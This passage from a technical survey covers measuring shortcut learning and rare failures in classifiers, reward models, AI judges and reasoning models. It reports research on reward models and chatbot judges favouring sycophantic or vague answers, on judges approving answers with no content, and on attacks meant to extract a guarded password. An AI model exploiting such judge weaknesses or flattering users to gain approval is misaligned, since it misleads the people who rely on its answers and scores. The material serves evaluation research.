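A natural cue doesn't need an attacker to become a problem, because a widely used model will come across it sooner or later. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 200,000 messages and misleads the model half the time. The overall failure rate $p$ is then one in 400,000. The probability of seeing no failures in $m$ random tests is

$$(1-p)^m\approx e^{-pm},$$

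which is about 78% for a test of 100,000 messages. Most tests of that size would therefore come out clean. If the model then reads a billion messages, the expected number of failures is $p$ times a billion, or 2,500.

Passing every test sets only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. After $m$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about $3/m$. For 100,000 tests, this is three in 100,000, which would allow 30,000 failures in a billion messages.

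*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to compare language models. The measured gap between two models depends on what counts as a failure, for example whether gibberish counts as well as harmful answers.

Developers can get better test data by taking it from real use. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, a new model writes replies to conversations that people had with an older one, and the developers count how often it misbehaves. This avoids unrepresentative datasets as long as people keep asking for similar things. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this method on about 1.3 million conversations and checked the predictions after release.

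Predictions for common misbehaviour were fairly good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to AlgeriaTech. It also reports that the method can't reliably detect anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages. *Deployment Simulation* suggests simulating more traffic to catch rarer failures, but each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many conversations.

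### Can near misses predict rare failures?

A count of failures leaves out how close each input came to causing one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that this is common in small models with safety training. Testing only one answer per request therefore makes a model look safer than it is.

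Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test input and use the highest of these probabilities to predict what will happen on a larger scale. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that one input in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They convert each probability $p$ to a score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of its rarity on the other. Extending the line gives an estimate of $Q(n)$ for values of $n$ much larger than the test.

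In the forecast, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose one test input in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Using natural logarithms, $-\log Q(n)$ is 9.21 and then 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. The next values are 5.18 for one input in 10,000 and 3.89 for one in 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. For one in a million, the forecast is about 5%, even though no test input came anywhere near that.

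Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The largest scale they tested was about a thousand times the size of the test set, so a forecast from a thousand inputs to a billion, which is a million times as many, goes far beyond the evidence.

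For a shortcut, one could record the probability a classifier gives the pattern's label on inputs where that label is wrong, and extrapolate from the highest values. This assumes that test and later inputs come from the same distribution, and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. The second assumption easily fails when the trigger is rare.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the test prompts described only the ordinary attacks, so the forecast was too low.

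Forecasts for real prompts were also too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They underestimated it for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

The proposed solution is to train the model until such forecasts become accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training needs large sets of inputs that include the rare kind, so it can't help with a trigger that nobody has thought of.

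Another approach searches for severe cases in stages and keeps track of how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep the test prompts that produce the worst behaviour, generate variations on them, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after three stages represent about one in a thousand of the original distribution. They used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 prompts.

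Eshra and colleagues used artificial strings of tokens as prompts, and their estimates changed substantially when they generated the strings differently. They therefore treat each estimate as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and warn against reading it as the rate in real use.

### Measuring rarity and errors separately

For a trigger that somebody has already found, it is easier to split the problem in two. The expected number of errors on inputs with the trigger is

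$$N\times c\times\varepsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $c$ is the trigger's coverage in real use and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate when the trigger is present. Measuring coverage requires only a search through raw text, without any labels or model predictions, so a developer can count a trigger in hundreds of millions of messages. To measure the error rate, the developer can write or collect a few hundred inputs that contain the trigger.

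Suppose the model in the earlier example gets 200 of 400 such inputs wrong. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 45% to 55%. At a coverage of one in 200,000, that is roughly 2,250 to 2,750 errors per billion messages. Those 400 inputs are far more informative about this trigger than 100,000 random messages, which would probably not contain it at all.

The interval leaves out two other sources of error. Inputs written for a test may be easier or harder than the ones people send, so real messages are better wherever the search finds enough of them. The coverage figure is also based on past messages, and the trigger may become more common later.

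## How does the measure carry over to language models, reward models and AI judges?

The calculations so far concern classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A chatbot produces free text with no fixed label to count, so researchers have to use something else, such as a score, a choice between two answers or a judgement about the reasoning. A reward model, which developers use to train chatbots, reads a request and an answer and returns a score. An AI judge is a language model that compares two answers and picks the better one.

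The trigger changes too. It may be a style, such as bullet points or flattery, or a strategy, such as trying numbers until one fits.

When a model compares two answers, the natural counterpart of generality is the share of pairs in which it prefers the answer with the feature. This share would mean little for ordinary answers, because a long answer, for example, usually differs from a short one in more than length. Someone therefore has to write pairs of answers that differ only in the feature.

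### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing too eagerly with the user). They used 100 questions per feature, and GPT-4o wrote the answers. They tested four reward models and, as judges, three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

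For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the answer with the added feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of three people who compared the two answers. The two measures are

$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|m_i-h_i|.$$

Skew corresponds to generality, and miscalibration corresponds to the error rate, with the human majority as the correct answer. Human skew, the paper's term for the share of pairs in which people prefer the added feature, corresponds to the true label rate. A good judge's skew should therefore be close to the human skew, which may be far from 50%.

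As with generality and the true label rate, the gap between the two skews is only a minimum for the disagreement.

### Why rewrite an answer twice?

If we build a pair by having a language model add the feature to an answer, the model usually changes other things as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typos. When asked to make the review start with a consonant, GPT-4o also corrected the typos. A reward model scored the original −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6. Comparing these scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, when the typos are the likely cause.

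Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o put the vowel back but not the typos, and the new version also scored −5.6, so the difference is zero, as it should be.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use the same procedure. GPT-4o first adds the feature to an answer $y$, which gives $y^{+}$, then removes it again, which gives $y^{+-}$. The reward model, which gives answer $y$ to question $x$ the score $R(x,y)$, scores both rewritten versions, and the original drops out:

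$$\delta=R(x,y^{+})-R(x,y^{+-}).$$

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such differences is unbiased if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. Typo corrections probably meet the first condition, since GPT-4o makes them whichever way it is rewriting. Changes in length are less likely to meet it, because padding an answer may add facts and shortening it again may remove different ones.

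The proof also covers the average score difference but not the skew, which counts only which answer in each pair scored higher. If a feature adds 0.1 points to every answer, its skew should be 100%. But if accidental changes also shift each version's score at random with a standard deviation of one point, the measured skew will be about 53%, even though the average difference is still 0.1. Skew also doesn't reflect the size of a preference. If a feature raises the score by 0.1 points in 90 pairs and lowers it by two points in the other ten, its skew is 90% but it lowers the average score.

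When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models, they found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggested. Part of the apparent effect came from other differences between those answers.

### The broadest preference was the least harmful

Of the five preferences that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured in reward models, the broadest was the least harmful by human judgement. The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, so miscalibration was only about 15% (12.6% elsewhere in the paper). Miscalibration was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, although the reward models preferred the vaguer answer in only about 61% of pairs and the one with more jargon in about 47.5%.

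A cut-off of 50 on skew, like the one Haraguchi and colleagues used for generality, would have missed jargon. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon slightly less than half the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the pairs, so the models did no better than chance on this feature.

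The low miscalibration for structure doesn't mean the models judged those pairs carefully. A rule that always picked the list would have disagreed with people on only about 10% of them, slightly less often than the models did. The word "good" in film reviews presents the same difficulty.

It is also not entirely clear how the pairs for structure were made, because the paper's appendix lists the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This seems more likely to be a copying mistake than the instruction GPT-4o followed. With that instruction, both answers would probably have kept their lists, and a skew of 89.5% would be hard to explain.

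The human judgements are also uncertain. Agreement was lowest for length, where, by the paper's scoring, the three judges were unanimous on only about one in six of the pairs that had a clear majority. Three other people might well have reversed many of these verdicts, so some of the measured miscalibration is probably noise. The three judges for vagueness were authors of the paper, because the questions needed expert knowledge. They agreed more often, but they had also chosen vagueness as a flaw to study.

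The chatbots acting as judges had different weaknesses from the reward models. They preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50% and the reward models slightly less often than people. A skew therefore depends on both the feature and the model, as generality does.

### Where do the preferences come from?

All four reward models were trained on the same set of human preferences, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from that set. People had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. A model could learn from either imbalance that the feature is a sign of quality.

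The paper also reports how strongly each feature correlated with preferences on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so on average people slightly disliked features that the model liked. This difference in sign matters more than the ratio between the two correlations, which the paper describes by saying the features are nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's.

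The paper suggests that reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their training data, but the figures for jargon fit another explanation at least as well. People chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data. The models chose it less often than that in the rewritten pairs, at 47.5%. People's choices seemed to change, since they chose it in only 20.9% of the rewritten pairs. Perhaps answers with jargon in the training data were often more expert in other ways, and people stopped choosing jargon once it was the only difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it appears in isolation.

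*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some differences between reward models to the language models they were built from. These differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Cleaning the preference data may therefore leave some of a reward model's biases in place.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to weaken the preferences by retraining. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other answer. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

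| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. For structure, the models chose lists less often and apparently also agreed with people less often, although the interval for agreement includes zero. The method probably overcorrects because the answer with the feature loses in every new training pair, so the model learns to mark the feature down even where people like it. A developer who had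 started with the feature with the highest skew would have worked on the one preference that people shared.

### Does the feature make the model choose a wrong answer?

Skew compares two answers of roughly equal quality, so even a skew of 100% could come from a slight preference that never outweighs a real difference in quality. A more direct way to measure harm is to add the feature to a correct answer, pair that answer with a wrong one, and check whether the model still chooses the correct one.

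Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. For school mathematics problems, they paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would do equally well on both comparisons.

None of the five did. An older model was no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded, so its apparent success came from length. Several newer models did worse on the padded answers. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have overcorrected. A pattern such as "longer answers are preferred" can therefore reverse from one reward model to the next.

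Fein and colleagues also added a phrase expressing uncertainty to the correct answer, which lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models significantly preferred the confident one. Training a chatbot on such scores could teach it to sound confident without reason.

The simplest case is a feature that never deserves approval. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges approve some answers with no content on five reasoning benchmarks. The approval rates vary widely between judges and fall to almost zero after targeted retraining. An empty answer is never correct, so every approval is an error and generality equals the error rate. The score therefore measures harm on those inputs without any correction.

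None of these tests shows how a chatbot would behave after training on the scores. Reber and colleagues point out that a reward model's sensitivity to a feature may not translate directly into the chatbot's behaviour. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the chatbot's behaviour probably also depends on how easily it can produce the feature and how much the feature raises the score.

### Patterns in the preference data

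Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search and statistical tests from UNMASK to RewardBench 2, a newer preference benchmark with six subsets. Their results describe which features are associated with chosen and rejected answers in the data, not what any model has learned, because they did not test a reward model.

The table shows one or two features from each of four subsets. We calculated the last column from the published odds ratios and shares.

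| Subset | Feature of the answer | Outcome | Odds ratio | Share with the feature | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | rejected | 6.11 | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Factuality | Section headings | chosen | 2.83 | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 | 84% | 72% |

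Most answers in the benchmark are rejected, so these results need to be compared with the base rate. Answers with section headings are chosen more often than answers without them, but still less than half the time. In the Ties subset, 84% of longer answers are rejected, but so are 72% of shorter ones, so the link between length and rejection is weaker than the 84% alone suggests.

In the Focus subset, bullet points are associated with rejected answers, whereas structured answers were usually chosen in the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. The same feature can therefore predict rejection in one preference dataset and selection in another. In the Math subset, the strongest pattern was a stock phrase offering to help the user solve the problem step by step, which was associated with chosen answers. In a subset about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns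 passed the tests.

The paper describes these results as recovering known biases of reward models. This is misleading for length, because the known bias is a preference for long answers, and long answers mostly lose in Focus and Ties. A reward model with that bias would score badly on these subsets, which could instead favor a model that marks long answers down.

The link between apologies and chosen answers in Safety may not be a shortcut, because correct refusals often include an apology. It would be a problem if a reward model gave high scores to apologetic refusals of harmless requests. Checking for this would require a test like the one by Fein and colleagues, in which the apologetic answer is the wrong one.

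### Shortcuts in reasoning

When a language model solves a problem in writing, the shortcut may be the method itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies solutions in which the model guesses, searches for or recalls a likely answer instead of carrying out the step the problem is meant to test. In one problem, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until a set of six primes matched. The answer was correct, but the solution skipped the number theory that the problem was supposed to require.

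No list of words can identify such a shortcut, because the same technique may be legitimate elsewhere. For example, trying candidate answers is fine if it is an accepted method for the problem and the solution rules out the alternatives, but it is a shortcut if the model recalls one likely answer, checks that it fits a single clue and stops. Ren and colleagues therefore define a shortcut by its role in the solution. A panel of up to three language models decides whether each solution contains a shortcut. The panel does not see the correct answer, and no model judges its own work.

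The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions. Part of this increase arises because only strong models attempted the easy problems. Counting only the strongest version from each model family still gives a large increase, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate. It was 42% on HLE's mathematics problems but 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is also among the hardest, possibly because PHYBench asks for formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers. The generality of "this model takes shortcuts when it reasons" therefore depends on the choice of problems, much as the score for "never" → contradiction depends on the dataset.

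These percentages cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers. Across eleven models, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers relied on a shortcut. The table gives both rates for four of these models on the competition and HLE problems combined. We calculated the last two columns from the published figures.

| Model | Shortcuts among all solutions | Shortcuts among correct answers | Accuracy with a shortcut | Accuracy without one |
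|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.1% | 8.2% | 26% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 21.2% | 43% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 21.0% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 44.1% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-4.1, the oldest of the four, took shortcuts most often and rarely got the right answer that way. Claude Opus 4.7 took them about a third as often, but was right as often with them as without them. How often a model takes shortcuts is therefore a poor guide to how often they lead to wrong answers. The table can't show whether shortcuts caused GPT-4.1's errors, because a model may guess only on problems it could not have solved anyway.

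A shortcut that reaches the right answer doesn't add to a benchmark's error count, but it makes the score overstate what the model can do, which matters once the model faces a problem where guessing doesn't work. To estimate the size of this effect, Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them give up instead. Under the strictest instructions, the shortcut rate fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So roughly three fifths of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, and the rest from sound solutions that the models no longer produced.

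These rates come from judges that make mistakes. On 300 solutions that experts had also labeled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds. This is plausible for hard problems, but the experts labeled no easy ones, so the panel's error rate on those is unknown.

The definition of a reasoning failure matters even more. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 written solutions that had a correct answer and at least one mistake in the reasoning. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the other 22, the model had corrected the mistake, made it in an attempt it later abandoned, or made it in a side point or calculation that didn't affect the result. Counting every mistake as a reasoning failure would have greatly exaggerated the problem in this sample.

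Counting mistakes can also miss shortcuts, because a numerical search may contain no mistakes at any step. Ren and colleagues used a program that checks individual steps for mistakes. It flagged 53% of the correct solutions without shortcuts and passed about 15% of the correct solutions that used shortcuts.

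## How should shortcuts be ranked when the measures disagree?

A pattern can be severe in one sense and not in another, so no single score can determine the ranking. A developer should record several scores for each pattern and rank by the one that fits the decision.

### What to record for each pattern

Six numbers are enough for most decisions. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

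| Quantity | What it takes to measure |
|---|---|
| Coverage | unlabelled inputs from the new source |
| Generality, with its 95% interval | the model's answers on inputs with the trigger |
| Base rate | the model's answers on all the inputs |
| True label rate | correct labels for a sample of inputs with the trigger |
| Accuracy where the cue misleads | correct labels for enough inputs where the pattern's label is wrong |
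| Causal effect | copies of the inputs without the trigger but with the same correct answer |

A developer with a long list of patterns can stop testing most of them early. Editing tests, for example, are worth running only on patterns that look harmful once some labels are available.

### Expected excess error

The total harm of a shortcut on a given dataset depends on how many inputs contain the trigger, and on how many more of those inputs the model gets wrong because of it. Multiplying the two gives the expected excess error:

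$$X=c\,(\varepsilon_{\text{with}}-\varepsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

Here $c$ is coverage, $\varepsilon_{\text{with}}$ is the error rate on inputs with the trigger, and $\varepsilon_{\text{without}}$ is the error rate on the same inputs with the trigger edited out.

Suppose a developer removes the trigger from 400 inputs, which corrects 100 errors and causes 12 new ones. The trigger therefore raises the error rate by 88/400, or 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 27. At a coverage of 3%, that is 660 extra errors per 100,000 inputs, give or take about 140.

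The 12 new errors matter because a cue often helps. Let $q$ be the true label rate, $m$ the rise in error that the trigger causes where the pattern's label is wrong, and $h$ the fall in error where the label is right. Then

$$X=c\,\bigl[(1-q)\,m-q\,h\bigr].$$

The result is negative if the shortcut prevents more errors than it causes. For the "Spielberg" model at the start, $c$ is 1%, $q$ is 90%, $m$ is 86 points and $h$ is 4 points, which gives five extra errors per 10,000 reviews, the same as a direct count.

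### Three patterns in three different orders

In this invented example, a shop uses a model to label 100,000 product reviews positive, neutral or negative. The word "excellent" is common, and the model usually interprets it correctly. "Cheap" is fairly common, but half the time customers use it to praise the price. "Sick" appears in 20 reviews, all by customers who use it as slang for "great".

| | "excellent" → positive | "cheap" → negative | "sick" → negative |
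|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the trigger | 8,000 | 3,000 | 20 |
| Generality (95% interval) | **97.8%** (97–98) | 78% (76–79) | 90% (70–97) |
| Base rate of the label | 55% | 30% | 30% |
| True label rate | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Error rate where the cue misleads | 75% | 60% | **100%** |
| Error rate on those reviews without the trigger | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate where the cue is right | 1% | 4% | no such reviews |
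| Error rate on those reviews without the trigger | 4% | 10% | no such reviews |
| Expected excess errors | 32 | **660** | 18 |

"Excellent" ranks first by generality, "cheap" by expected excess error, and "sick" by worst-group error. "Cheap" ranks last by both generality and worst-group error. Subtracting the base rate from generality doesn't help much, because "sick" then ranks first and "cheap" second.

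If the shop wants fewer mistakes on reviews like these, it should fix the "cheap" shortcut first. Fixing "excellent" would help less, because that word causes 260 errors but also prevents 228.

A worst-group ranking ignores frequency, so it puts "sick", with 20 reviews, ahead of "excellent", with 3,000. It is still the right choice for a shop that wants an acceptable error rate for every group of customers, or that has no idea how its reviews will change. The error rates in this ranking also need confidence intervals. For "sick", 20 errors in 20 reviews give an interval of about 84% to 100%, all of which is above the error rate for "excellent".

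The same contrast appears in real measurements. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban or country types. Each training picture has two cues, the background and an object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow), and each cue matches the car's type 95% of the time. The model was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix of cues as the training data. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background mismatched the car, 11.2 points lower when only the object did, and 69.2 points lower when both did.

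The last group has by far the highest error rate, but it makes up only 0.25% of the training mix. In 10,000 pictures drawn from that mix, it would produce about 18 errors, while the group where only the background misleads would produce about 84. Li and colleagues point out that worst-group accuracy measures only pictures where both cues mislead, so they report all three drops.

### Changing the weights

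Expected excess error depends on the data, so a developer who expects the data to change should put in the expected coverage $c'$ and true label rate $q'$. If errors differ in cost, each kind also needs a weight:

$$X'=c'\,\bigl[(1-q')\,k_{\text{wrong}}\,m-q'\,k_{\text{right}}\,h\bigr],$$

where $k_{\text{wrong}}$ is the cost of an error where the pattern's label is wrong, and $k_{\text{right}}$ the cost of an error where it is right. The formula assumes that the trigger's effects $m$ and $h$ stay the same within each group.

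If the shop starts selling skateboards, "sick" may become much more common. It would cause more excess errors than "cheap" if it appeared in more than about 730 reviews per 100,000, or 37 times its current frequency. If the shop sees a 10% chance of 2,000 such reviews per 100,000 and a 90% chance of no change, the expected number of excess errors from "sick" is 196, well below the 660 from "cheap".

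A change in a word's meaning can matter as much as a change in its frequency. Suppose the shop's review form starts asking "What was excellent, and what wasn't?", and the share of reviews containing "excellent" that aren't positive rises from 5% to 30%. Even if the word is no more common, its excess errors rise from 32 to 1,392.

Costs can also reverse the order. Suppose an error on a negative review costs the shop ten times as much as any other error, because an unhappy customer gets no reply, and that all the non-positive reviews with "excellent" are negative. In units of the cheaper error, "excellent" now costs 2,372, "sick" costs 18, and "cheap" costs −150. The "cheap" shortcut saves the shop money because it catches 90 more complaints, although it mislabels 750 more satisfied or neutral reviews.

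### How slice-finding tools weigh size against error

Some tools search a dataset for groups of inputs, called slices, on which a model does unusually badly. A slice consists of all inputs with certain feature values, such as customers who are male and live in Germany. These tools also have to rank large slices with a moderate error rate against small slices with a high one.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, considered a weighted sum of size and error for their tool, Slice Finder. They rejected it because users would find the weight hard to set. Slice Finder instead measures how far a slice's losses exceed those of the remaining data:

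$$\phi=\sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}.$$

$S$ is the slice, $S'$ is the rest of the data, $\psi$ is the average loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions) and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the losses. The user chooses a minimum effect size $T$. Slice Finder takes the slices that reach $T$ and pass a significance test, and lists those with the fewest conditions first. It breaks ties by putting larger slices first, and breaks any remaining ties by effect size.

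The ranking therefore depends heavily on the threshold. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The slice of men has 20,000 people and an effect size of 0.28, while the slice of people with doctorates has 400 people and an effect size of 0.33. The slice of men ranks first with a threshold of 0.25 but drops off the list with a threshold of 0.3.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, do use a weighted sum:

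$$\text{score}=\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right).$$

The first part rewards slices whose average error, $\bar e_S$, is high relative to the average error over all the data, $\bar e$. The second part penalizes small slices, where $|S|$ is the number of inputs in the slice and $n$ is the total number of inputs. A higher weight $\alpha$ favors error over size, and in the experiments the top slice became smaller as $\alpha$ rose.

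At $\alpha=0.5$, SliceLine's score is half the difference between two ratios: the slice's average error to the dataset's, and the dataset's size to the slice's. Doubling the relative error and halving the slice's size therefore doubles the score, although SliceLine describes this setting as balanced and says the score should stay the same. The score also can't be positive at this setting, because the slice would need to contain more errors than the whole dataset. SliceLine returns only slices with positive scores, so it would return nothing.

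A slice gets a positive score only if it contains more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ of all the errors, which is about 5.3% at $\alpha = 0.95$, the default in the experiments, and about 1% at $\alpha = 0.99$. Choosing the weight $\alpha$ by this threshold is more useful than treating it as a balance between size and error.

Suppose the shop's model makes 8,000 errors on its 100,000 reviews. With $\alpha=0.95$, SliceLine scores "cheap" at 1.2, "excellent" at −1.0 and "sick" at −239. "Sick" ranks above "cheap" only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.998, and the default minimum size of 1% of the data would also exclude it. In Slice Finder, with each error counted as a loss of 1, the effect sizes are 0.66 for "cheap" and 4.8 for "sick". "Cheap" comes first if the effect-size threshold is below 0.66, and only "sick" remains if it is higher. *AutoSlicer* (2022) orders its search by p-value. Either a larger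 slice or a larger rise in error lowers the p-value, so this ordering gives no explicit control over the trade-off between them.

Sagadeeva and Boehm object that Slice Finder can miss the worst slices because it puts simple slices first. For example, if the slice of reviews containing "cheap" passes the threshold, the tool leaves out the slice containing both "cheap" and "plastic", even if the model does far worse on it.

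Slice-finding scores are good for locating errors, but they can't replace an editing test for grading shortcuts. They compare a slice with other inputs, which may simply be easier, whereas expected excess error compares the same inputs with and without the trigger.

### When shortcuts interact

All of these rankings assume that each pattern's severity is independent of the other patterns. That assumption fails when an input contains several cues, because the effect of each cue depends on the others.

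Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works this out for a simplified linear model. The input has a core feature, which is genuine evidence for the label, and several cues. Each has a weight, and the model adds up the weights for and against the correct label. If the core feature points to the correct label, the model is right when

$$s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{helpful cues}}s_j\;>\;\sum_{\text{misleading cues}}s_j.$$

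The model misclassifies the input once the misleading cues reach the combined weight of the core feature and the helpful cues.

In one of Alavi's cases, the core feature has a weight of 1 and two cues have a weight of 0.8 each. If both cues help, the total is 2.6. If one misleads, the total is 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1, and the model is still right. If both mislead, the total is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the model is wrong. Testing one cue at a time on ordinary inputs would find no errors, even though the model is wrong whenever both cues mislead.

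Removal tests have the opposite problem. When both cues mislead, removing either one leaves 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is enough for a correct answer. Each cue's expected excess error then includes the same mistake, so adding the two figures counts it twice.

Fixing a shortcut can also do damage. In a second case, the core feature is right on 80% of training examples, and three cues are right on 95%, 88% and 60%. Training on plenty of such data gives each feature the weight $\log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, where $p$ is how often it is right. The core feature's weight is 1.39, and the cues' weights are 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. To fix a cue, the developer edits the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label, then retrains the model, which brings the cue's weight to zero. The table shows the total for several groups of inputs, and the model is wrong wherever the total is negative.

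| Cues that mislead | Nothing fixed | First cue fixed | First and second cues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.84 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| Second only | 2.74 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| First and second | −3.15 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| All three | −3.96 | −1.01 | 0.98 |

Fixing only the first cue, which is the strongest, makes the model wrong on inputs where only the second cue misleads, because the first cue was helping the model reach the right answer there. Fixing the second cue as well prevents these errors. The third can stay because it has less weight than the core feature.

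The lowest total rises with each fix. Alavi proves that in this model, fixing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy for particular groups. A developer who tracks only worst-group accuracy would therefore miss those drops.

Li and colleagues had found this effect in UrbanCars and named it after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. They used a training method that protects the worst-hit groups, but gave it information only about the object beside the car. The drop in accuracy when only the object was misleading shrank from 11.0 points to 0.5, but the drop when only the background was misleading grew from 15.4 points to 31.4. The drop when both were misleading shrank from 68.8 points to 54.9, as Alavi's result would suggest.

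The rule held almost exactly in simulations. Alavi fitted linear models to 100,000 examples each, and the rule was wrong about 0.39% of 7,680 groups, all close to the boundary between right and wrong. It predicted the direction of change after a fix in 99.4% of cases. But the rule depends on editing all the training data. When Alavi edited only half, the cues kept some of their weight, and about 35% of the predicted drops in accuracy occurred.

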